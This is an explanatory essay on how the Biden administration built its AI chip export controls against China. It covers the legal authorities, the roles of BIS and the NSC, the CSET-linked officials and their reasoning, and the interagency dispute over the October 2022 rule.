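# How the Biden White House built AI chip export controls, 2021 to 2024

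## How United States export controls work and who decides them

Export controls are government rules that restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country and who abroad may receive them. Between October 2022 and January 2025, President Joe Biden's administration used them to cut China off from the most capable chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and from much of the equipment used to make them. Two institutions did most of the work on these controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The National Security Council (NSC), a White House body run by the national security adviser, coordinates security policy across departments.

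AI chips are dual-use. Developers join thousands of them to train a single system. OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 for ChatGPT, Alex W. Palmer wrote in The New York Times Magazine in 2023. The same kind of computing power helps to model nuclear explosions, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

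### The statute and the regulations

An export licence is BIS's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. Most American exports do not need one. Whether a seller has to apply depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it.

The legal authority for these controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Earlier statutes carried expiry dates, and Congress often let them lapse. For most of the period from 1994 to 2018, presidents kept the system running on emergency powers, according to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. The 2018 Act has no expiry date. It directs the president to control exports of items under US jurisdiction and "reexports", meaning shipments from one foreign country to another, whether the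 shipper is American or foreign. Control over reexports matters for chips because factories in Taiwan make more than 90 percent of the most advanced ones.

Congress included a statement of policy in the law, now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code. Under that policy, the government should restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential and so harm American security, but "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy". Congress considered controls shared by several countries the most effective, and controls that the United States imposes alone on widely available goods generally less effective. Both officials who wanted to deny China computing power and companies that complained of lost sales and unrestricted foreign rivals could find support in this text. The Biden administration did not ask for a new statute before it acted. A former Commerce official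 told the magazine The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials in 2025, that the White House team took the existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go".

BIS carries out the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations centre on the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and technology. Each entry has a classification number, a technical description and a reason for control. The description for an AI chip consists largely of performance figures, so changing one figure can bring a product under control or remove it from control.

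### The tools

End-use controls can require a licence for an item that is not on the control list, because they depend on what the item will be used for. Under the October 2022 rule, for instance, an exporter needs a licence for goods intended for a supercomputer in China or for producing advanced chips there. American companies, citizens and permanent residents also need a licence under the rule to support advanced chip production in China, even if they are only repairing a machine.

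The Entity List names foreign organisations that may receive specified US-controlled goods only under licence. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides who goes on it. Treasury takes part where appropriate but, according to GAO, does not vote. The committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so any voting department can block a removal.

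US controls still apply to American goods once they are abroad, and they also cover foreign goods that contain more than a minimal share of controlled American content. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) extends these controls to goods made abroad if the maker used certain US technology or software, or a plant whose main equipment was made with such technology. The rule can therefore cover a chip that contains no American parts and never enters the United States.

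How much a licence requirement restricts trade depends on the policy for granting licences. For advanced chips bound for China, the Biden rules set a presumption of denial, which means BIS refuses an application unless the applicant's evidence overcomes the presumption. Officials told GAO that they still weigh each case. Some lawyers regard the policy as an effective ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). BIS can change the licensing policy while keeping the licence requirement, as it did in January 2026 when it moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

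BIS can act quickly because the 2018 Act exempts its rules from the usual duty to publish a proposal and hear comments before a regulation takes effect. Partly to keep buyers from stockpiling, the bureau issued its main chip rules of 2022 and 2023 as interim final rules, which it can enforce before the public comment period ends. It can act even faster, and privately, by using an "is informed" letter to tell one company that a named product now needs a licence. In late August 2022 officials gave Nvidia such a notice covering the A100 and H100, its leading AI chips, about six weeks before BIS released the public rule.

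### Who drafts, who reviews and who settles disputes

GAO examined how seven departments contributed to the October 2022 rule and two October 2023 rules. Only Commerce drafts the rules, while Defense, Energy and State supply technical expertise and review the drafts. BIS drew in particular on Energy officials who know advanced semiconductors. Treasury, Justice and Homeland Security also review the drafts. The White House Office of Management and Budget circulates the text among the departments and reviews it too. BIS also consulted a standing technical committee with members from industry and government.

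The NSC has no column in that table. GAO's account of the drafting mentions it once, as the source of information that BIS received in January 2022. Former officials who spoke to The Wire China gave it a far larger role, saying its staff pushed the plan from the start and got the departments to support it. The accounts differ partly because they used different sources. GAO was tracing formal steps and relied on interviews with and documents from the seven departments. The Wire China relied on recollections, many of them anonymous, from people closer to the White House discussions.

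Congress created the NSC in 1947 to advise the president and to help departments work together. Its statutory members are the president, the vice president and the secretaries of state, defense, energy and the treasury, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2022). The commerce secretary has no statutory seat and takes part at the president's request. People also use "the NSC" to mean the staff who work for the national security adviser, and officials usually mean the staff when they say the NSC wants or opposes something.

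Policy disagreements go through a series of committees. NSC staff chair interagency policy committees, where assistant secretaries handle day-to-day business. Disputes they cannot settle go to the Deputies Committee, where the deputy national security adviser convenes the second-ranking officials of the departments concerned. The next level is the Principals Committee, where the national security adviser convenes the department heads, and the president makes the final decision.

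Commerce, Defense, Energy and State review individual licence applications under a different process, which has votes and deadlines. If the four disagree, the chair of an Operating Committee, whom the commerce secretary selects, decides. A dissenting department can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries and then to a board of the four secretaries, both of which decide by majority, and finally to the president. The departments must finish within 90 days of the application's registration, but the president has no time limit.

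Commerce chairs every committee in the licensing process, but White House officials chair the meetings that decide what a new rule should do. Commerce could therefore end up drafting a rule that it had argued against.

### What the first Trump administration left behind

For years BIS had loosened controls on technology trade with China. Until shortly before 2021, it waived licence requirements for controlled goods going to civilian users in fields such as aerospace and microelectronics, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021). American exports of chipmaking equipment to China, excluding sales through third countries, rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

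President Donald Trump's first administration tightened the controls mainly by restricting sales to named companies. On 16 May 2019 BIS put Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and phones, on the Entity List along with 68 of its affiliates outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cited a US indictment of Huawei on 13 counts, including violations of US sanctions on Iran. Suppliers now needed a licence to send the listed companies anything subject to the regulations, and applications faced a presumption of denial. Within days the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) issued a temporary general licence that let some dealings continue. In August the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) listed 46 more affiliates.

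The listing hurt Huawei less than officials had expected. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told The Wire China that there was "a massive gap" between the pain the administration promised and the pain it inflicted. The cause lay in the words "subject to the regulations". As Akin Gump's *Commerce Adds Huawei, Its Non-US Affiliates Worldwide and Others*, a law firm's note to clients, explained, the phrase covered:

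- goods located in the United States
- goods of American origin anywhere
- foreign goods with more than a minimal share of controlled American content
- the direct products of American technology controlled for national security reasons

Suppliers argued that goods which never left American shores were not American exports, and they went on selling.

The figures in Palmer's article fit Allen's account better than Palmer's own, in which the 2019 listing itself left Huawei struggling to survive. Huawei still had 18 percent of the world smartphone market in 2020, according to the analysis firm Canalys. Its revenue fell by nearly a third in 2021, and its market share was down to 2 percent by 2022. Some of that decline reflects the sale of its Honor phone business in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor under its new owners, and Honor resumed buying American technology, which shows how easily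 a control that applies to named companies can miss its target.

The steep fall came after BIS had extended the FDPR. A May 2020 rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020) put certain foreign-made items under US control if the seller knew they were going to a company with a special footnote on the Entity List, and BIS gave Huawei and its listed affiliates that footnote. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker, now needed a licence to supply Huawei with chips made in Taiwan and shipped from there. Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, told Palmer that the rule put every semiconductor on the planet under American law. Every fab, or chip factory, uses some American tools, and on Wolf's reading one such tool among a hundred others is enough to bring a fab's chips under the rule. Huawei had used advance warning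 to build up stocks, and Biden officials later wanted surprise for that reason.

Late in 2020 BIS added Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chipmaker, to the Entity List. SMIC was the country's best hope of making its own chips, whereas Huawei bought them. The restriction fell mainly on technology for chips below 10 nanometres, an industry label in which smaller numbers mean more advanced chips. Exports to listed companies could continue under licence. Between November 2020 and April 2021 BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC, according to the Congressional Research Service.

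The Trump administration also pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales to China of the most advanced machines from ASML, a Dutch company. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Washington needed the Dutch government to act, and the Biden administration inherited that dependence along with the legal tools.

### The main Biden rules and the people behind them

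Allen told Palmer that Trump's officials had targeted companies, while Biden's targeted industries. The table follows the Congressional Research Service and gives the dates the rules appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Officials often refer to the 2022 rule and the 2023 rules by the earlier dates on which BIS released them, 7 October and 17 October.

| Published | What the rule did |
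|---|---|
| 13 October 2022 | Required licences to send China advanced AI chips, goods for supercomputers and advanced chipmaking equipment, and widened the FDPR |
| 25 October 2023 (two rules) | Caught chips designed to fall just below the 2022 limits, covered Chinese-headquartered companies abroad and revised the equipment controls |
| 5 December 2024 (two rules) | Controlled high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips), applied the FDPR to more chipmaking equipment and added 140 names to the Entity List |
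| 15 January 2025 | Set licensing conditions for AI chips sold almost anywhere in the world (the "AI diffusion rule"); the second Trump administration announced its rescission in May 2025 |

These officials recur in accounts of how the rules came about, with the posts they held under Biden:

- Jake Sullivan, national security adviser
- Tarun Chhabra, NSC official whom several former colleagues call a key architect of the policy
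- Peter Harrell, NSC senior director for international economics
- Jason Matheny, deputy director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy
- Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan, White House technology advisers
- Chris McGuire, White House and State Department official; McGuire (2025), in *Export Control Loopholes*, told Congress of working on export controls in both places
- Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary
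- Alan Estevez, under secretary of commerce for industry and security, the head of BIS
- Thea Rozman Kendler, assistant secretary of commerce for export administration
- Matt Borman, deputy assistant secretary of commerce for export administration

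## The officials behind the plan and their case for cutting off chips

Four of the officials who shaped the controls had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened at Georgetown University in January 2019 and planned to spend its first two years on AI and advanced computing. Jason Matheny was its founding director, and Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan researched technology and national security there. For *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* (August 2025), WIRED interviewed more than ten former officials and policy experts about how the group's ideas became policy.

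The other main source of ideas was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel Congress created to study how AI could strengthen national security. Matheny was a member, and Chris McGuire led research for it.

### What they proposed in 2020 and 2021

*Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020) listed ten ways for the United States to work with its allies on AI. Chhabra was one of its five authors, and Matheny and Khan commented on the work. One recommendation was to "exploit hardware chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage of production that only a few firms can carry out, so a government with power over those firms can hold up everything that depends on them. China was importing more than $260 billion of semiconductors a year, one and a half times the value of its oil imports, and could not make leading-edge chips at home. *Agile Alliances* proposed that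 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agree on controls on chipmaking equipment, which would make China more likely to keep depending on imported AI chips. The United States, Taiwan and South Korea would then coordinate the terms on which they sold those chips to China.

That April, Khan and Flynn (2020) set out the reasoning in more detail in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. They urged governments to refuse licences for lithography machines that could make transistors of 45 nanometres or smaller. That was a severe limit, since factories had been mass-producing chips of that size since 2007. The exporting countries already required licences for such machines but usually granted them. Khan and Flynn recommended continuing to sell chips to Chinese buyers with peaceful commercial purposes and denying them only to the armed forces and the surveillance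 apparatus. CSET's policy brief *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* likewise recommended keeping China dependent on the United States and its allies for advanced chips.

In *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy*, Buchanan (2020) described modern AI as the product of computing power, algorithms and data. According to WIRED, he also warned that the United States was probably running out of time to restrain China's access to computing power.

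The Commission sent Congress a 750-page report in 2021. WIRED quotes the Commission's recommendation for export controls on advanced chipmaking equipment, coordinated with allies. "We realized we had a chokepoint in the semiconductor supply chain," McGuire told The Wire China, adding that the Trump administration had shown the government had the legal tools to use it.

### From research to the White House

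By 2021 all five had joined the Biden administration. Buchanan, a Georgetown professor and CSET fellow, became director for technology and national security on the NSC staff and later the White House special adviser on AI, Gregory Allen said at *International AI Policy* (2024), an event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). McGuire spent a decade as a State Department civil servant and served under Biden as the NSC's deputy senior director for technology and national security, according to *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview on ChinaTalk, a podcast about China and technology. Matheny left in 2022 to run RAND, a research organisation that often works for the government.

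Work on the chipmaking equipment plan began as early as the presidential transition, according to The Wire China and WIRED, which relies on one former official for the point. The plan therefore came into government almost directly from the 2020 papers. The ban on selling AI chips came later, and the papers had not recommended it.

### The argument for controlling computing power

Governments can control computing power more easily than algorithms and data, the other two parts of Buchanan's triad, which can cross a border as files. Computing power comes from machines that somebody has to build and ship. Evidence was also growing for scaling laws, the pattern in which AI models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power and data. If the pattern held, a country short of chips would fall behind in AI. In late 2025, Buchanan said on ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and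 Cyber* that when he arrived at the White House in 2021, he was convinced that AI was important for national security and that computing power was central, but he couldn't prove either to anyone.

The argument also depended on China being unable to make do with older chips. Khan and Flynn compared chips with the same number of transistors but different transistor sizes, and estimated what each would cost to manufacture and run for three years. Chips with smaller transistors were faster and cheaper. A developer could in principle use more of the older chips, but the expense would make it hard to compete in any field that needs a lot of computation.

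Very few firms could supply advanced chips. As of 2019, 94 chipmakers had or planned the capacity to make chips with transistors of 180 nanometres or smaller, but only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States had or planned it at 5 nanometres. Each new generation of factory had cost more than the last, and companies that could not sell enough chips to pay for one had dropped out. Firms from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan had more than 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment, and China produced about 2 percent of the world's equipment.

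Khan and Flynn concluded from this that denying equipment would stop China from building a substitute for foreign chips. Chinese firms then had 15.2 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity, or 3 percent after adjusting for how advanced the chips were. The proposed controls would reduce these shares to 10.6 percent and 0.2 percent. The decline would take time because machines already in China would run until the end of their working lives. Khan and Flynn assumed that China would lose all its capacity at 45 nanometres and below, so the figures describe complete success, with the Dutch and Japanese governments taking part, and do not indicate how likely that was.

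Khan and Flynn expected toolmakers to lose little in the long run. They reasoned that the world's demand for chips does not depend on where they are made, so toolmakers would replace sales lost in China with sales in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States. They cited ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, who had said that machines the company could not ship to one country would go to customers in another.

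Equipment controls, however, would take years to have their full effect, and in the meantime Chinese developers could still buy the best American chips. Refusing to sell those chips would immediately limit what Chinese companies could train.

### Why dependence stopped being enough

Khan and Flynn had favoured continued sales because a ban would give Chinese chipmakers customers they could not otherwise win. A Chinese company that can buy a good foreign chip has little reason to buy a worse one from SMIC, and SMIC then earns less money to improve its factories. Continued sales also meant that Washington could withhold chips later.

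As the Biden team formed in 2021, some officials decided that this was no longer enough, WIRED reported. Nobody knew what a developer might achieve with huge numbers of the most powerful chips, and China could still train powerful models on chips from American suppliers. The Wire China describes the AI chip controls as an extension of a plan that began with equipment. Neither article quotes Khan on why the earlier advice changed, although Khan helped design the controls and has since defended them, telling The Wire China in 2025 that unlimited sales of a weakened version of Nvidia's B300 chip would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy".

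The change made the equipment controls more important. Under the 2020 proposal, Chinese chipmakers would have faced both foreign competition and a shortage of machines. Once the United States refused to sell its best chips, it had to rely mainly on the shortage of machines to hold them back, which it could not create without the Netherlands and Japan.

Experts warned at the time that a ban could prompt companies around the world to build supply chains without American technology, according to WIRED. In January 2026, Sullivan answered in The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* that China's leaders had declared they would end the country's dependence on American chips long before the controls existed. Khan and Flynn had reported the same ambition in 2020, including plans to spend $150 billion on the chip industry over ten years. Sullivan's answer is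 incomplete, because even if the Chinese government had always wanted independence, it could reach it sooner once its technology companies had to buy Chinese chips.

### What the officials feared

The administration publicly justified the controls by citing China's military modernisation and human rights abuses that relied on surveillance technology. Former officials gave WIRED a longer list of reasons, and different people stressed different ones. WIRED does not attribute most of these reasons to named officials.

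Some officials were concerned about military uses of supercomputers rather than directly about AI. They pointed to reports that a Chinese company might have used American software to design chips for a supercomputer on which China developed hypersonic missiles. Khan and Flynn had made a similar argument, listing hypersonic weapons, nuclear weapons and cryptography among the uses of supercomputers. Other officials worried about what AI might do, such as produce propaganda on a large scale, break into computer networks automatically or help someone make a biological weapon, and about abilities that nobody had yet foreseen.

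Some officials were thinking explicitly of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a system that surpasses people in all intellectual fields. They reasoned that a powerful AI system might help its owners build a better one, which would help them build an even better one. The first country to build such a system could then keep extending its lead, and a rival that started only slightly behind might never catch up.

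These fears do not all support the same policy. A government worried about missile design could block chips for weapons laboratories and supercomputers, while one worried about surveillance could block sales to the police and the companies that equip them. Khan and Flynn's 2020 plan allowed for both restrictions while letting ordinary companies keep buying chips. Only a concern about the total computing power available in China gives a reason to block sales to a Chinese internet company with no known military customers, because that company might train the system the government fears. Fear of AGI and fear of abilities that no one can predict are both concerns of this kind.

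Alan Estevez, who ran BIS after more than three decades at the Pentagon, told WIRED that military planners would prefer to face a Chinese opponent with worse technology, whether or not AI was about to reach a turning point. That argument is much older than the one about AGI, and it may explain how people with very different expectations of AI could support the same rule.

In 2022 Sullivan also brought several agencies together in the White House Situation Room for a planning exercise on an AI race between the United States and China. Participants considered how such a race might unfold, from trade wars to actual wars and possibly the arrival of AGI, and how the government would respond, according to The Verge. The details and results are classified, but Sullivan disclosed that every scenario assumed the export controls would stay in place. "Maybe that was a failure of imagination on my part,"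 he said, after President Trump had let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. The Verge gives only the year of the exercise, so it could have come before or after the October rule. Because the scenarios assumed the controls, the exercise is weak evidence for how officials decided to impose them.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

Sullivan explained the reasoning behind the controls on 16 September 2022, three weeks before BIS released them. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), he told a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead". He said this was no longer enough for technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". In this passage he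 spoke of "competitors" and did not name China.

Under a sliding scale, the government relaxes its limits as American technology improves. The buyer gets better products every few years but stays roughly the same distance behind. If the limits stay fixed while American chips improve, the distance grows each year. The new doctrine therefore gave officials a reason to keep a threshold unchanged even after the chips below it were old. Sullivan did not say where the thresholds would be.

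In the speech, Sullivan also gave export controls a more aggressive purpose. He said that restrictions imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine had forced it to use dishwasher chips in military equipment, and that controls could be "a new strategic asset" for harming adversaries. The year before, at the Commission's summit, Sullivan (2021) had warned in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* about rivals that used their dominance of critical technology supply chains to coerce others. By September 2022, the White House was preparing to use its own position in the chip supply chain.

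In the interview with ChinaTalk, Buchanan discussed how a lead in computing power gives the United States time but does not by itself make the country safe. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was more sceptical, and at the end of Biden's term she called the controls "speed bumps" for China.

Former officials told The Wire China that Sullivan also described the controls as a "small yard, high fence" and that Biden wanted them kept narrow. The yard is the set of restricted technologies, and the height of the fence is how strictly the government restricts them. The phrase fits the September doctrine as written, which called for the largest possible lead only in "certain technologies". Sullivan told the same audience that perhaps 80 percent of America's success would depend on 20 percent of technologies.

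Computing belongs to that 20 percent because so much else depends on it. In the speech, Sullivan said that advances in computing were leading to discoveries in virtually every scientific field. Even a rule that covered only a handful of chips could therefore affect Chinese work on medicine and climate as well as weapons. Paul Triolo raises a different problem in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*. He argues that an effort to protect a narrow set of technologies gradually took in large parts of the semiconductor and advanced computing industries.

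### Objections and replies

Dean Ball, a lead writer of the second Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told The Wire China in 2025 that the military justification was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". Ball argued that the Chinese military would use AI whether or not Nvidia could sell its H20 chip in China, and that the real effect was on ordinary use by consumers and businesses. On this view, the controls' purpose was economic competition.

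Biden's officials reject that description. Sullivan told The Wire China that the most advanced AI would bring "strategic, military, and intelligence advantages" that the United States should never surrender. Chhabra told WIRED that American technology should not help adversaries build AI to use against American troops and critical infrastructure. Matt Axelrod, who led export enforcement at BIS under Biden, said the United States had consistently denied using export controls for economic leverage. Axelrod was answering a narrower charge than Ball's, since a government can refuse to bargain over its controls and still intend them to weaken a competitor's economy.

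Economic aims were part of the thinking. Khan and Flynn counted it as a benefit that chip factories would move from China to democracies, and according to WIRED, key officials believed that AI could bring major economic as well as military advantages. In the September speech, Sullivan said that America's edge in science and technology was both a domestic issue and a national security issue. But the officials also knew that the controls would make Nvidia and the American toolmakers lose sales in a large and growing market, so they were probably not simply protecting American business. The evidence fits the view that officials saw China's general technological strength as a security problem. If so, Ball is right that the controls reached well beyond the Chinese military, but that does not make the security motive a pretence.

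A second objection is that the worst fears were guesses. WIRED's reporters, who were not hostile to the policy, agreed that some of them were "vague or far out". BIS released the rule about eight weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, when few people outside the field expected much from language models. By contrast, it was easy to foresee lost sales, Chinese retaliation and a stronger incentive for China to make its own chips. Buchanan accepts that there was no proof in 2021 but argues that events have since borne out the group's hypotheses. Officials at the time could instead argue that waiting for proof could mean waiting until China had already bought the chips. That argument has some force, but it could justify restricting almost any promising technology. It is more persuasive for AI chips because it relied on a specific claim that other people could check, that more computing power produces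 better models.

Other critics look at where the ideas came from and who paid for them. CSET started with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, whose causes included risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy was aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea of restricting hardware to control AI development. This idea first became popular among people working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. The article also accuses Washington think tanks of supporting the government's China policies uncritically.

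The network was influential. Allen told The Wire China that CSET and the Commission were the two most influential institutions outside government in thinking through possible policies, and former colleagues regard Chhabra as a key architect of the policy Biden adopted. Some members of the group also have an interest in how people judge that policy now. Chhabra, for example, leads national security policy at Anthropic, an American AI developer that gains if Chinese rivals are short of chips.

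None of the officials quoted in WIRED or The Wire China addresses the grant. In their 2020 papers, Khan and Flynn advised governments to keep selling chips to Chinese businesses, which is some evidence against the idea that a donor's agenda produced the ban. People outside the network also supported restrictions. Trump's officials had already restricted sales to Huawei and pressed the Dutch over ASML's machines. Estevez, who came from the Pentagon rather than CSET, agreed with Chhabra that China should be constrained, though he recalled arguing with him "all the time" about how broad the restrictions should be.

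## How the October 2022 rule was decided, drafted and timed

Policy work on chipmaking equipment began during the presidential transition, nearly two years before BIS released the rule on 7 October 2022. *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis and Hsia, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, provides the fullest account of the early part of this period. Chivvis and Hsia interviewed 33 former Biden officials and warn that some may have described their own roles too favorably.

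### Approval in principle

McGuire, Chhabra and the NSC's international economics staff first worked out which stages of chip production the United States could block and which legal powers it could use. By the summer of 2021 the NSC's technology staff had set out its approach in an internal strategy paper, which the Principals Committee approved. A first plan for the controls was ready by late 2021. The department heads therefore agreed quite early that there should be controls, but not on how far they should go. Chivvis and Hsia report that this disagreement and industry lobbying delayed the rule until October 2022.

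President Biden had signed off on the controls by early 2022, according to The Wire China. Former officials recalled him telling his staff to "use a scalpel" and "be surgical" with the export rule. Four people with knowledge of his instructions said he told his team to "go for the jugular" in the broader economic and technological competition with China. Neither instruction specified which chips and machines the rule should cover.

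GAO's chronology starts when the plan reached Commerce. BIS officials said they received information from the NSC in January 2022 and began developing the rule that spring. GAO does not say what the NSC sent. The officials also drew on public comments about emerging technologies that BIS had collected in 2018.

These dates form a plausible sequence, with a plan in late 2021, presidential approval and a handover to Commerce around the turn of the year, and drafting from the spring. But if Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, it is unclear what "final decision" Chivvis and Hsia mean when they write that the departments were still delaying one months later. Most likely, Biden approved the aim and the main legal tools but left the list of chips and machines open. WIRED's account supports this, since Estevez, who joined the government only that spring, remembers the argument over the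 list.

### The dispute over breadth

According to Chivvis and Hsia, the NSC, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department were on one side of the argument, and Commerce, the Treasury and the Office of the US Trade Representative were on the other. The Treasury was the most outspoken. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, thought it was better to keep China dependent on American technology for longer.

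Treasury officials believed China would catch up whatever Washington did, so a ban would only speed up China's development of its own industry. China might end up about as capable as before but no longer in need of American suppliers. If sales continued, American technology would stay in Chinese systems, and Washington could use that as leverage in future AI negotiations with China. They held this view even though they thought China had a record of stealing intellectual property and of saying one thing and doing another.

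The Treasury's argument resembles the one Khan and Flynn made in 2020 for selling chips to Chinese businesses. But they expected China to stay dependent because it would lack the machines to make such chips itself, whereas the Treasury doubted that anyone could slow China down much.

NSC officials answered, as Sullivan did later, that China meant to end its dependence anyway, and that until it did, the chips would help the Chinese military and Chinese hackers develop AI models. They also wanted to act quickly because they assumed that AI capabilities grow exponentially with computing power, so a modest early restriction would make a large difference later. Separately, the Pentagon worried that China's armed forces were catching up with America's.

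Much of the disagreement was over how long China would need to make good chips without foreign machines. If it needed only a few years, the ban would delay China little and American companies would lose a large market. If it needed much longer, the lead the NSC hoped to gain was worth more than the Treasury's leverage. CSET and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had argued that China would find it very hard to make the machines, and the NSC staff who had come from those organizations accepted that.

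Commerce's position is less clear, because the sources attribute three different objections to it. Estevez told WIRED that the White House pushed to restrict more items, while Commerce wanted a more tailored list. Raimondo and her deputies wanted to secure allies' cooperation first, according to The New York Times' *With New Crackdown, Biden Wages Global Campaign on Chinese Technology* (2022). From late 2021 they argued in meetings that if the United States acted alone, it would hurt its own companies while Chinese firms bought the same technology from foreign competitors. Chivvis and Hsia mention briefly that Raimondo shared the Treasury's more liberal view.

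One person could hold all three views, but they imply different policies. An official who wants allies to join first can accept a very broad rule once they have, but one who thinks China will catch up regardless cannot. The Times account is the best evidence of what Commerce was arguing in 2022 because it came out six days after the rule's release, draws on interviews with two dozen current and former officials and industry executives, and describes an objection that the finished rule appears to reflect.

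The White House's own economic staff do not seem to have opposed the plan as a bloc. The NSC's international economics team worked on it from the start, and its senior director, Peter Harrell, helped craft the rule. In March 2022 Brian Deese, who ran the White House's National Economic Council, joined Sullivan and Raimondo on a call with the heads of the three big American toolmakers, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research. One executive familiar with the call told The New York Times that Sullivan said the United States was seeking to freeze Chinese technology and would restrict equipment together with allies. The sources describe the Trade Representative's office as sceptical but do not report its arguments.

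Three weeks after the rule's release, Estevez spoke publicly at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. "We do not balance trade with national security", he said, according to CNAS's transcript, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). He added that nobody had ever told him to balance the two and that he did not coordinate with his counterpart for trade at Commerce.

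The department had a reason to talk this way because critics were calling it timid. "This should have been done a year ago," one former official said in a news report carried by Prasashan on the day the rule came out. Estevez's denial may be true of his own instructions but leave out the argument among officials senior to him. It also doesn't address the Treasury's argument, which was largely about American leverage over China and only partly about trade.

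### How the departments came to agree

Several former officials credit Chhabra with getting Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to support the plan. They praise his determination and his skill with the bureaucracy but give few details of what he offered or to whom. To assess the risks, the NSC's technology staff worked with the Pentagon and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and informally consulted leading AI companies. The departments that sided with the NSC were also the ones whose experts BIS needed to draft the rule, while the Treasury only reviewed the drafts.

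Much of the argument over how broad the rule should be then became technical. Experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State spent months going through spreadsheets of dozens of tools made by American companies, the Times reported. For each tool, they asked whether a factory could use it to make advanced chips and whether a Japanese or Dutch company sold something comparable. If a tool could help make advanced chips and had no comparable Japanese or Dutch alternative, Washington could block its sale without losing the business to a foreign rival.

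The final control list covered about 11 tools, and Estevez said at CNAS that only American companies made them. This partly met Raimondo's objection. It also gave the White House an answer to the toolmakers, who had heard in March that the government would act with its allies and then saw it act alone. The NSC told the Times that the measures were consistent with the March message because they controlled only American tools that had no foreign competitor.

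That was accurate for the tools named on the list, but another section of the rule required American companies to get a licence to send many other kinds of goods to China's advanced chip factories, including goods that foreign competitors could supply. So although the compromise narrowed the tool list, American toolmakers could still lose sales to those competitors.

### The plan for China and the controls on Russia

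At the end of 2021, when Russian troops were massing on Ukraine's border, officials were already planning to apply the foreign direct product rule to China. Two people familiar with the matter told The Wire China that at a Christmas party that year, Sullivan asked why Washington should spare Russia a measure it was already preparing for China. The administration used the rule against Russia first, in February 2022, immediately after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

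This account relies on those two people, but it fits the other dates. According to Chivvis and Hsia, a plan for China existed by late 2021, so Sullivan had one to refer to.

The China plan gained momentum in 2022, the Times reported, as the United States tried out its economic weapons on Russia and the invasion of Ukraine made a Chinese attack on Taiwan seem more real to American officials. The measures against Russia differed from the China plan in that 37 other countries joined them. Washington exempted countries that imposed similar controls on Russia, and Estevez said at CNAS that it would do the same for controls on China.

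At that event Estevez also said that the government should use the FDPR judiciously. In 2025 he told WIRED, "Obviously we started using it like candy."

### Estevez and the drafting

Raimondo had recruited Estevez over Zoom in 2021, after he had left the Pentagon for a consulting job. He took office in the spring of 2022. Soon afterwards, Chhabra and Matheny told him over breakfast that they were planning something big and would need his help. If WIRED and The Wire China have their dates right, Biden had already approved the controls and BIS had been holding the NSC's information since January, so Estevez could influence what the rule covered but was too late to influence whether there would be one.

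Estevez's appointment makes it harder to describe Commerce simply as the reluctant department. Raimondo argued for going slower, but she had picked Estevez, a former Pentagon weapons buyer, to run the office that would write the rule. He told the CNAS audience that she wanted him partly because he looked at exports from a national security perspective and was not an export control lawyer.

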